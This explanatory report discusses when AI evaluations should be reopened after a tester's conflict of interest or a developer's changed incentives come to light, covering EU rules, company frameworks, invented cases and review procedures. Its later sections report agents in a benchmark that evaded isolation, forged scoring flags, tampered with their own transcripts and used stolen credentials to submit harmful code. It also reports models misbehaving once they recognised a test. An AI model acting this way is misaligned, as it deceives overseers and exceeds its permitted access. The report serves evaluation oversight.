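Developers set their own rules for when to reassess a model's risks. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has raised a concern about a tester. Each report is an opportunity to correct a test result that is no longer supported, but the schedule doesn't ensure that anyone re-examines the old test.

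OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on changes in capability. A low score for one model can cover later models built from the same underlying model until OpenAI has reason to expect a big jump in capability. Learning that the first model's tester had a conflict of interest isn't such a jump, so a strict reading of the rule would let the doubtful score keep covering new models, although it would be sensible to check that score first.

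The clause on less careful competitors in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its protections, but doesn't require it to repeat any earlier test when competition increases.

A rule about late disclosure also depends on someone being willing to disclose. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

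Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what staff share, particularly about security. But an employee may be the only person outside management who knows how many times the company ran a test or which version it submitted. If staff believe they could be fired for telling an evaluator, the evaluator is less likely to learn these facts, even if the company has promised in its policy to correct any result that proves unreliable.

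### Triggers and who can enforce them

| Rule | What triggers a new look | Does the trigger concern the tester or the developer's incentives? | Who can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 36 | A notified body stops meeting the rules | Yes, the tester's independence | The national authority |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | A substantial modification of the system | No | The act itself requires a new assessment |
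| AI Act, Article 44 | The certificate expires, or the system no longer complies | No | The notified body |
| AI Act, Articles 90 and 92 | A suspected systemic risk, or too little information about compliance | No | The AI Office |
| 2026 regulation, independent experts | Serious doubt about an expert's independence | Yes, the tester's independence, but it leads only to the end of the appointment | The Commission |
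| 2026 regulation, closed proceedings | Misleading information, broken commitments, failed measures or changed systemic risks | Only indirectly, through the developer's conduct | The Commission |
| Digital Omnibus, closed investigations | Changed facts, broken commitments or misleading information | Only if the decision relied on the tester's independence or on a commitment the developer broke | The AI Office |
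| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | An expected jump in the capability of a derived model | No | OpenAI |

Only Article 36 connects a tester's loss of independence to results the tester has already issued. None of the triggers in the table is a change in the developer's incentives, so Anthropic's share listing in November 2026, for example, would not by itself have required a new assessment. Under the European rules on closed cases, a developer's incentives matter only after they have led it to mislead a regulator or break a binding commitment, and someone outside the company has found out.

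## Which changes are grounds for reopening an evaluation?

European law allows an old certificate to be reopened when its issuer turns out not to be independent, but most AI evaluations never lead to a certificate. For these evaluations, researchers have variously proposed that a conclusion could lapse when a stated condition fails, lose support in proportion to what changed, expire on a fixed date, or stand until an expert decides otherwise. Most of these proposals concern changes to the AI system, so anyone who learns that a tester had a conflict of interest has to adapt them.

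### Conclusions that lapse automatically

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the developer deploys the model. The list would also define how large a change must be to matter. If a condition failed, the conclusion would lose its status until an auditor had reviewed it.

The advantage is that nobody has to decide to act, so an embarrassed developer or evaluator can't delay. But the rule covers only the conditions on the list, and all three of those examples describe the system. If the list doesn't include a condition that the evaluator have no financial tie to the developer, the conclusion would remain in force even after such a tie was discovered.

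It is easy to add a condition that new ties between tester and developer reopen an evaluation, but much harder to specify how large a tie must be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed standard for what should trigger a new certification, whereas accountants have financial thresholds. They also warn auditors against overreacting. If every new tie counted, METR's conclusions about Anthropic could lapse because a METR employee became friends with someone at Anthropic.

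*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) favours a stricter default, taken from the aviation standard DO-330. Under that standard, a relevant change invalidates an earlier approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. By the same rule, a developer would have to prove that a hidden tie made no difference. Placing the burden on the developer is sensible because it often has the best records. But records can rarely prove that a tester tried hard enough, so almost every hidden tie would lead to a new test.

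### Invalidation in proportion to the change

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme as part of a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The scheme records which components each piece of evidence depends on and labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the default response depends on that label and on the size of the change.

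| Dependency | Very small change ("patch") | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Re-test | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a re-test can't support new decisions in the meantime, but it can still support an existing approval until a stated deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim.

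Srivastava's example is an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. Four pieces of evidence support its use. After a major change to the model, one is invalid, another needs to be re-tested, a third needs to be reviewed, and the fourth is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the model.

The components include the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and monitoring, but not the tester. Srivastava records the tester's independence on a separate scale, from I0, where the team that builds or operates the system tests it, to I3, where the tester is an outsider with no commercial dependence on the outcome. For systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm, the rules require only that some evidence come from above I0. A tester's independence could therefore fall from I3 to I1 without invalidating the evaluation.

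An organisation could add the tester's independence to the list of dependencies, but the table would then sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose the organisation labelled independence critical and the developer bought the tester a year after the test. The evidence would count as invalid under the table, although the purchase could not have affected the measurements. The table is designed for evidence that was sound at first and then went out of date, whereas evidence from a tester that had a tie to the developer all along may never have been sound.

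R-BED also has no way of adding up small changes, as Srivastava acknowledges. Accenture's business with Anthropic, for example, could grow through dozens of modest contracts, none of them a major change.

Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. There is slight evidence that selective rechecking saves work. In the invented scenarios of *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change* (2026), a selective method ran 45 stages, compared with 96 for redoing everything. Selective rechecking may save less work in AI evaluations, because it is harder to list everything a judgement about a model depends on.

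### Expiry dates and expert judgement

An expiry date forces a reassessment even if a conflict of interest stays hidden. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives profiles an expiry date and also lists events that end them early, such as the removal of a critical control. The listed events concern the AI agent and its use, not the tester.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that the renewal date should depend on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. As an illustration, they suppose that confidence in a decision falls over time as

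C₀ · e^(−λt)

where C₀ is the confidence at the start, λ is the rate of decay and t is the time since then. The organisation needs new evidence once confidence drops below a threshold τ that it has set for that decision, which happens after ln(C₀/τ)/λ. Suppose confidence starts at 95% and halves every 12 months. A decision that requires 80% confidence needs new evidence after about three months, and one that requires 50% needs it after about 11.

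Discovering a conflict of interest lowers confidence suddenly, not along a smooth curve like this. If news of a secret payment cut confidence from 91% to 60% in the third week, the organisation would need to respond then, not in the third month. An expiry date is therefore a useful backstop, but the organisation also needs a rule about conflicts.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) relies more on judgement. It proposes that a body overseeing evaluators check some evaluations at random, along with high-consequence ones and any that drew credible complaints. The random checks are particularly valuable because they can catch problems nobody has reported. If the body found a conclusion unsupported, the evaluator would have to reanalyse the data or do more testing at its own expense. A separate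 panel would examine disputed findings.

Without such a body, the people closest to the problem have to raise it. Charnock and colleagues point out that reviews triggered by events often depend on the developer to report the event, and that the developer and evaluator may disagree about whether it justifies a review. If the event is a conflict of interest involving both of them, both may prefer not to report it.

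### Six questions to ask

None of these proposals gives a complete test for when news about a tester's independence or a developer's incentives justifies reopening an evaluation. Together with the precedents from finance and medicine, they suggest six questions. No standards body has adopted this synthesis, and nobody has tested it. The questions apply only to facts that readers had not already taken into account.

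1. Was the condition present at the time of the test? For a purchase or a job move, the date that matters is when the talks began.

2. Did the conflicted party control anything that the result depends on? This could be the version tested, the elicitation, the scoring, the choice of runs or the wording of the report. An employee who owned shares but only maintained the computers gives little reason for concern. The narrower the person's role, the less there is to recheck.

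3. Does the likely bias favour the published conclusion? If a tester with shares in the developer reported that its model was dangerous, the conflict makes the finding more credible.

4. Does a current decision still rest on the result? This includes decisions about later models for which the developer reused the score.

5. Is there independent corroboration? It is rare even for ordinary benchmarks. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups. A modest disagreement between two testers is therefore weak evidence that one of them was biased.

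6. How severe and reversible is the possible harm? Srivastava applies stricter rules if harm would be either severe or irreversible, and doesn't relax that classification because a safeguard exists. This is a sensible precaution here, since the doubtful evaluation may be the main evidence that the safeguard works.

The answers lead to one of three actions: record, review or re-test. Recording means noting the news and its date beside the published result. In a review, someone without the conflict of interest rereads the existing evidence and contracts.

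Recording the condition is enough if no current decision rests on the result, if the condition arose after the test, or if the conflicted party controlled nothing important. It is usually enough if the bias would have worked against the published conclusion. Otherwise, the result needs at least a review.

Whether to review an evaluation or re-test the system depends mainly on whether the distortion would show up in the records. A transcript can show that someone scored an answer wrongly, but it can't show what the model would have done if the tester had tried harder. A re-test is therefore justified when the conflicted party controlled the elicitation, no independent party has confirmed the result, and the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse.

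### Five invented cases

Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot's safeguards in March by making 300 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. All 300 fail, and the evaluator reports that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. A cloud company relies on this report to offer the chatbot to the public. Nobody else has tested the safeguards, and a failure could cause irreversible harm. The last three questions therefore have the same answers in every case below, and each answer is a reason for caution.

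| News | Present in March? | Control over the result | Would the bias or error favour the conclusion? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer secretly funded the evaluator | Yes | The evaluator chose the attempts and scored them | Yes | Re-test |
| The developer bought the evaluator a year later | No, unless talks had begun | None in March | No effect in March | Record |
| The developer filed to list its shares in September | Perhaps, but readers already knew it wanted a pass | The developer supplied the version tested | Yes | Record |
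| A tester was negotiating a job with the developer | Yes | The tester scored 30 answers | Yes | Review |
| An unconflicted tester made a scoring error | Yes | The faulty script scored every answer | Yes | Review |

In the first case, a leaked contract shows that the developer provided most of the evaluator's income through a charity. The evaluator may have chosen weak attempts because it wanted to keep that income. Rereading all 300 transcripts would confirm that those attempts failed, but not that better ones would have. Another evaluator has to design and run new attempts.

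The purchase is a reason to attach a note to the report and ask in writing when the sale talks began. If they began before the evaluator finished in March, the case is much like that of the secret funding. If they began in the autumn, the March figure is still valid, but the cloud company should use a different evaluator for the next test.

The share listing gives the developer a stronger reason to want good results, but the developer already had a strong one, and the filing is not evidence that it submitted a misleading version. The cloud company should still read the filing, because it may contain facts that matter more than the listing. For example, if the filing showed that the developer's own staff had defeated the safeguards in February, that would justify an immediate review.

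In the fourth case, the tester scored 30 of the 300 answers and had no other role. A colleague can rescore those 30 from the transcripts in a day or so. If the transcripts no longer exist, the evaluator can drop the 30 answers and work out what the rest support. When all of *n* independent attempts fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 0.99% for 300 attempts but 1.10% for 270, so the evaluator could no longer claim a rate below 1%. The evaluator would need 29 more failed attempts to restore the claim, not another 300. But if the same tester had also designed the attempts, the evaluator would need to run a full re-test.

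The scoring error is the case most likely to change the result, but a policy that reopened evaluations only after conflicts of interest would miss it, because it involves no conflict. Suppose a script counted any answer containing "I can't help" as a refusal, even if the chatbot went on to help. The evaluator should rescore all 300 answers, which requires no new attempts. If six contain real help, the success rate was 2% and the published conclusion was wrong.

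The verdicts also depend on the facts the cases share. If a separately funded second evaluator had made its own attempts and reached the same result, a review would probably be enough for the secret funding. If the developer had withdrawn the chatbot and not reused the result elsewhere, every case would only require recording the news.

### A finding is not false because of who paid

The source of a tester's money has no bearing on whether the safeguards work, as a developer could point out, but reopening a result doesn't assume that it was wrong. In one invented example from *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change*, a change in some of the underlying evidence left three of four records without current proof, although all four stored values were still right.

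The objection is strongest when outsiders can check the finding. If an evaluator publishes a mathematics test's questions, the model's answers and the scoring code, anyone can rerun the scoring, so the evaluator's income matters much less. For a confidential bioweapons test, readers have little to rely on except the evaluator's judgement, so a conflict of interest weakens the finding much more.

### Rivals could use reviews to cause delay

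A competitor could file repeated complaints to keep a product under suspicion. To limit this, a reviewer could require complainants to name a specific fact, its date and the part of the test it could have affected. Complainants should also declare their own interest. The reviewer should disregard a second complaint about the same fact unless it adds evidence.

A competitor's motive is not a good reason to ignore its complaint. Many of the researchers who criticised LMArena worked for a competitor of the companies they studied, but they showed that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the platform.

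It is harder to decide whether customers should keep relying on a result during a review. When an important assumption fails, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends suspending any reliance that depended on it, then investigating how far the problem extends. If an accusation alone justified suspension, any competitor could halt a product by making one. A reasonable compromise is to wait until someone has confirmed the basic fact, such as that the payment was made. This may take only a day, but even that delay may be too long for the most severe hazards.

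Developers could also misuse reviews by asking to reopen only the results they dislike. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem with optional assessments, which developers may commission when they expect good results. The same six questions should therefore apply whether a result helped or hurt the developer.

### Frequent reviews could exhaust the testers

Re-testing old models takes scarce evaluators away from new ones. That is reason enough not to re-test after every piece of news, but it is a much weaker objection to a graded response, in which evaluators sort all the news, review some of it and re-test in only a few cases. Suppose evaluators receive 30 pieces of relevant news in a year and each re-test takes 20 working days. Re-testing every time would take 600 days. Sorting all 30 pieces at half a day each, doing ten reviews at two days each and re-testing twice would take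 75 days.

Many reviews don't need a specialist in frontier AI. A lawyer can check whether a contract gave the developer control over publication, and a biologist can rescore answers about pathogens. For reviews that do need one, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently worked for a developer could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors but not lead the audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions another proposal, for a regulator to keep a list of auditors and rotate assignments among them. Rotation would bring in reviewers with fewer ties to the original work, but each would need time to learn the developer's systems.

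The shortage also affects the quality of reviews. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about AI risk, so a reviewer with no financial tie to the developer may still share the original tester's blind spots.

### Penalties for disclosure encourage concealment

The most serious objection is that people will hide their conflicts if disclosing them leads to a long review. Suppose a tester who owns shares expects a 20% chance of being caught hiding them. If disclosure leads to a re-test that takes 20 working days, the tester is better off hiding the shares unless the penalty for being caught is equivalent to more than 100 working days (20 ÷ 0.2). If disclosure leads only to a two-day review, the penalty needs to exceed only 10 days.

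A graded response therefore makes it easier for testers to be honest, but it should also treat concealment more harshly. The default could be a review if a tester promptly reports a tie, and a re-test if someone else uncovers a tie that the tester deliberately hid. R-BED has a similar rule for system components, requiring a re-test after any change larger than a patch when the evidence declares no dependencies.

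The rule must also stop people from gaining by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass because records were missing. But their proposal to make evaluators pay for reanalysing unsupported conclusions could discourage evaluators from reporting their own mistakes. An exemption for prompt self-reporting would reduce that problem.

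Penalties still do little if discovery is very unlikely. At a 2% chance of discovery, even a two-day review would be worth avoiding unless the penalty exceeded 100 days. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers at developers, which could raise the chance of discovery. Evaluators' staff would need similar protection, because a colleague may be the only person who knows that a tester was discussing a job.

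## How is a reopened evaluation carried out?

A reviewer who reopens an evaluation should start with the quickest step that could settle the doubt. This is usually reading contracts, which may take only a day or two. A completely new evaluation can take months and is worth commissioning only if the quicker steps leave the question open.

### Four steps, from cheapest to most expensive

| Step | Question | Result that ends the process | Rough effort |
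|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the conflict and its dates | Could the conflict have affected the test? | It began too late, or the person involved controlled nothing important | Days |
| Re-read the stored transcripts and scores | Do the records support the conclusion? | They clearly contradict it, or they support it and nobody doubts how hard the testers tried | Days to weeks |
| Have an unconflicted team rerun a sample on the same version | Does the system behave as the records suggest? | The results match, and the only doubt was whether the records were honest | One or two weeks |
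| Commission a new evaluation | Would a better test reach a different conclusion? | The new conclusion confirms or replaces the old one | One month to several |

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tested in March refused all 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, but the developer had secretly funded the evaluator.

The reviewer first needs to know when the funding began and when the testers made their last choice about the report. That choice may have come weeks after the last test attempt, because people can soften a summary until the day they publish it. The review can end if the developer and the evaluator first discussed money after publication, but it has to continue if they signed the contract before then.

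Next, someone with no ties to the developer rereads the transcripts and scores the answers without seeing the original scores. If several answers contain real help, the original conclusion was wrong, and there is no need to run the chatbot again to prove it.

If the transcripts look sound, a new team could repeat 60 of the 300 attempts on the same version. If the chatbot's true rate of helping were 5%, it would help at least once in 60 tries about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), so the sample would probably expose a tester that had invented its results. At a true rate of 2%, the chance falls to about 70%. Even 60 failures would support only a claim that the success rate is below about 5%, so the team could use the sample to check the original records but not to replace them.

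In this case, the reviewer should probably commission a new evaluation instead of rerunning the old one, because the main worry is that the original attempts were too weak, and the same attempts would fail again.

### A stricter reviewer can look like a worse system

Two honest reviewers can score the same work very differently, which complicates re-reading. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews, in 14 batches, for faults such as long delays and frozen video. One reviewer scored every batch and worked alone until May 21. A second, stricter reviewer then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. Their results on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

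Leaving chance aside, the average score for a batch is

θ + s₁γ₁ + s₂γ₂

where θ is the agent's true reliability, s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the batch that each reviewer scored, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how generous each reviewer is. When the stricter reviewer took over half the work, the average would have dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.79) even if Zara had not changed. Zara's reliability actually rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period, so the change of reviewers hid most of the improvement.

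Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the first reviewer had scored every batch. The correction works only if both reviewers receive equally difficult interviews and neither becomes stricter or more lenient. The study covers one agent and, in effect, two reviewers, so the gap could be much smaller elsewhere. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is some outside evidence for the corrected trend.

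The same method can help separate a conflict of interest from ordinary leniency. Suppose a new reviewer rescores a conflicted tester's work and marks 8 percentage points more answers as harmful. The new reviewer should also rescore some of that tester's work on other developers' models, where there was no conflict. If the gap there is 6 points, most of the difference is due to the new reviewer being stricter, and only about 2 points may be due to the conflict. If there is no gap, the conflict is a much more likely explanation.

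### Flag, restrict, monitor or withdraw

People may keep using the system during the review, so someone has to decide how far to trust it in the meantime. The mildest measure, which takes almost no effort, is to add a dated note beside the published result that describes the part in doubt.

A developer can also limit access. In the chatbot example, it could offer detailed answers about pathogens only to verified laboratories and leave everything else unchanged. If the doubt concerns only one kind of harm, this is better than restricting the whole product.

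Extra monitoring is useful when someone can act on a warning in time. A company can reverse a wrong refund the next morning, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen, so monitoring for severe and irreversible harms has to block an answer before the user sees it. The developer should also check that the monitoring doesn't rely on the evaluation that is in doubt.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems* offers a way to choose among these measures. It advises criminal justice agencies to assess systems immediately if they influence detention, sentencing or release, if they monitor individuals, or if they have drawn complaints, errors or legal challenges. The agency then assesses the system as if it were newly proposed. If the system passes, the agency keeps it, adding safeguards if necessary. If the agency would now generally avoid such a system,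 it looks for an alternative, and if there is none, it applies the strongest safeguards available. The agency stops using any system that is prohibited.

The guidance was not written for conflicts of interest, but a customer can easily adapt its main question by asking whether they would approve the system today if the doubtful evaluation did not exist. If not, the customer needs a good reason to keep using the system without restrictions.

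Withdrawing a system is the strongest measure, but the way a developer does it can obstruct the review. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, according to METR (2026). This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented outside investigators from running it. A developer that withdraws a system should keep a working copy in a secure environment for reviewers.

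### Choosing and paying the new tester

The developer shouldn't choose who repeats the test, because it could pick an evaluator known for leniency. The first evaluator shouldn't choose either, since it has its own reputation to protect. A regulator or a group of customers could choose the evaluator, or draw a name at random from a list of qualified ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

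The developer can still pay for the reopened evaluation, particularly if it hid the conflict of interest. It should pay a fixed amount to an independent fund before the work starts, so that neither the fee nor the choice of evaluator depends on the result. The fund should also set aside money to repeat some of the new evaluator's tests, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution audits, because an evaluator can be careless even without a conflict.

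If no such fund exists, the developer could announce the re-test before it begins and name the evaluator, the question and the expected date. Readers would then know that a test had taken place, so the developer would find it much harder to drop an unfavourable result quietly.

The first result can influence the second even if the new evaluator is honest. A team that knows the first test found nothing may give up after a few failed attempts. If the team knows about a secret payment, it may expect to find something wrong, or worry that a clean result will look like a waste of money. The team should write down its tasks, its methods and the score that would change the conclusion before it sees the earlier scores.

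Withholding the old evaluation from the new team also has a drawback, because the first testers may have found effective prompts or software that the second would miss. The new team could test the system on its own first and record the result, then read the earlier transcripts and try anything it had overlooked. Readers could then see how much the old material changed the outcome.

The developer should be able to correct factual mistakes without influencing the conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. In current practice, the developer can have more control than this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

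### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident, the Hugging Face attack, but faced many of the same practical problems as a review of a conflicted evaluation. The attack grew out of OpenAI's July 2026 run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, or "flag". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark would score them.

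Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days, or more than $20,000 per investigator per day. An evaluator that refuses fees may still depend on the developer for the most expensive part of the work.

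OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the planned fixes, or the unsanctioned message boards that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using in training since May. A reviewer would need older records to determine whether the same behaviour had affected earlier test scores.

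The investigators also had to work out whether they had received the right transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way can show how the attack worked, but they are poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board.

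To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of the transcripts were missing, they could see only a little over 90% of that activity. Anyone reopening an evaluation can use a similar check if a second record exists, such as a billing log that counts every run.

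The transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, an agent had made the record display a different command from the one it ran. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but could not rule out more sophisticated tampering that left no trace.

Transcripts were still far more informative than scores. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. METR notes that OpenAI's setup did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so a passing score could have come from a forged flag.

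Most transcripts ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of words, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a concern because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent label, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. A model from another developer might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential data.

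In a September 9 letter citing the New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and limited the data to a single week. The investigators gave a similar account, although OpenAI did supply more data when they asked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope. The Office of Representative Casar objected that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had requested. Publishing the logs would let other experts check the findings, but it could also expose stolen credentials and techniques that attackers could reuse, so it might be better to give the logs to a regulator.

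### What METR wants from the next investigation

On July 28, 2026, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller inquiry would need. It wanted investigators to establish what had happened and why, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and to determine whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

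METR asked for four main kinds of access: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. At OpenAI, its investigators got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, and the role of training was outside their agreed scope. METR also suggested retraining without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be far more expensive than reading transcripts but could give much stronger evidence about the cause.

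A review of a conflicted evaluation would not always need all of this. If the only doubt is about scoring, transcripts are enough. But if a developer may have trained its model to fail a hazard test, the reviewer needs to look at the training data, because repeating the test would only produce another failure.

### Old versions, missing logs and leaked questions

The version that the first evaluator tested may no longer exist. Zhang and Esposito point out that a supplier can update a model without changing its name. They estimate that after about five weeks, unrecorded changes could shift Zara's reliability by as much as its largest official update, although the estimate is imprecise. A rerun six months later under the same product name may therefore test a different system from the one first evaluated.

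If the developer can't restore the old version, the reviewer can test the current one. That may be enough for customers who have already switched to it. Testing the current version can't establish whether the original conclusion was right, so any other decision that relied on the old result needs separate evidence.

Missing logs can be harder to replace. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from the rest of the record and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. If an evaluator kept only final scores, the reviewer has nothing to re-read and has to go straight to new tests.

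If test items have leaked, the reviewer needs new ones, which may be easier or harder than the old. The reviewer can measure the difference by running both sets on a model that finished training before the leak. Suppose that model scores 40% on the old items and 32% on the new ones. If the disputed model scored 50% on the old items and scores 42% on the new ones, the 8-point drop probably reflects harder questions. If it scores only 25% on the new ones, the leak may have inflated the first result.

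If the test software has changed, the team should make a similar comparison. If the old software still works, the team can run the same model with both the old and new software and see how far the scores differ. If it no longer works, the team can't tell how much of the difference between the old and new scores comes from the software. It should then report the new score on its own and not present the difference as a change in the model.

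### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, so a re-test can repeat the first test's mistake. The agents on ExploitGym had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with the transcripts.

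Models that realise they are being tested do not always behave better. According to the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes realised that a scenario was testing for a particular kind of misconduct and then deliberately engaged in it. The post also describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but broke that rule when the tool was corrupted. The behaviour stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed, so what looked like deception may have been confusion.

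Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. This suggests that a re-test in an artificial setting could give a very misleading estimate of how often customers will see a problem. The figure comes from the developer, and it does not prove that the agents had recognised the original test, because the instructions, tools and safeguards may all have differed.

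A team should run the same scenarios in the original test setup and in one that closely resembles normal use, with clear instructions in both. The realistic version may need many more runs. If a behaviour occurs in 20% of test runs but only 0.2% of realistic ones, the team would need about 1,500 realistic runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The model's written reasoning can help explain a difference. The ExploitGym agents, for example, discussed the scorer openly. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript without such comments is only weak evidence that the behaviour was natural.

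### Records to keep from the first test

A later reviewer can work only with what the first evaluator and the developer saved. The most useful records are:

- the contract, every payment or free service, and dated declarations of interest from everyone who worked on the test, including any talks about jobs or a sale;
- the exact model version, its hidden instructions, tools and filters, and a promise from the developer to keep a working copy for an agreed period after it retires the model;
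- every run, including failed and discarded ones, with complete transcripts and a time for each action;
- the name of the person or program that scored each answer, and a sample of answers that two people scored separately;
- the test software in a form that will still run, and some private test items that nobody has used;
- any material the developer redacted, with the reason for each redaction;
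- the decisions that relied on the result, so that the reviewer knows whom to warn.

The Council on Criminal Justice's guidance calls for a post-review record of how the new assessment differs from the original, who approved the final decision, what conditions apply and when the next assessment is due. That record would help a second reviewer avoid repeating the first one's work.

The evaluator should store these records where the model can't alter them. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misconduct. People can tamper with records too, so an independent archive could hold an encrypted copy from the day the test ends, under a contract that lets a reviewer open it without either company's permission.
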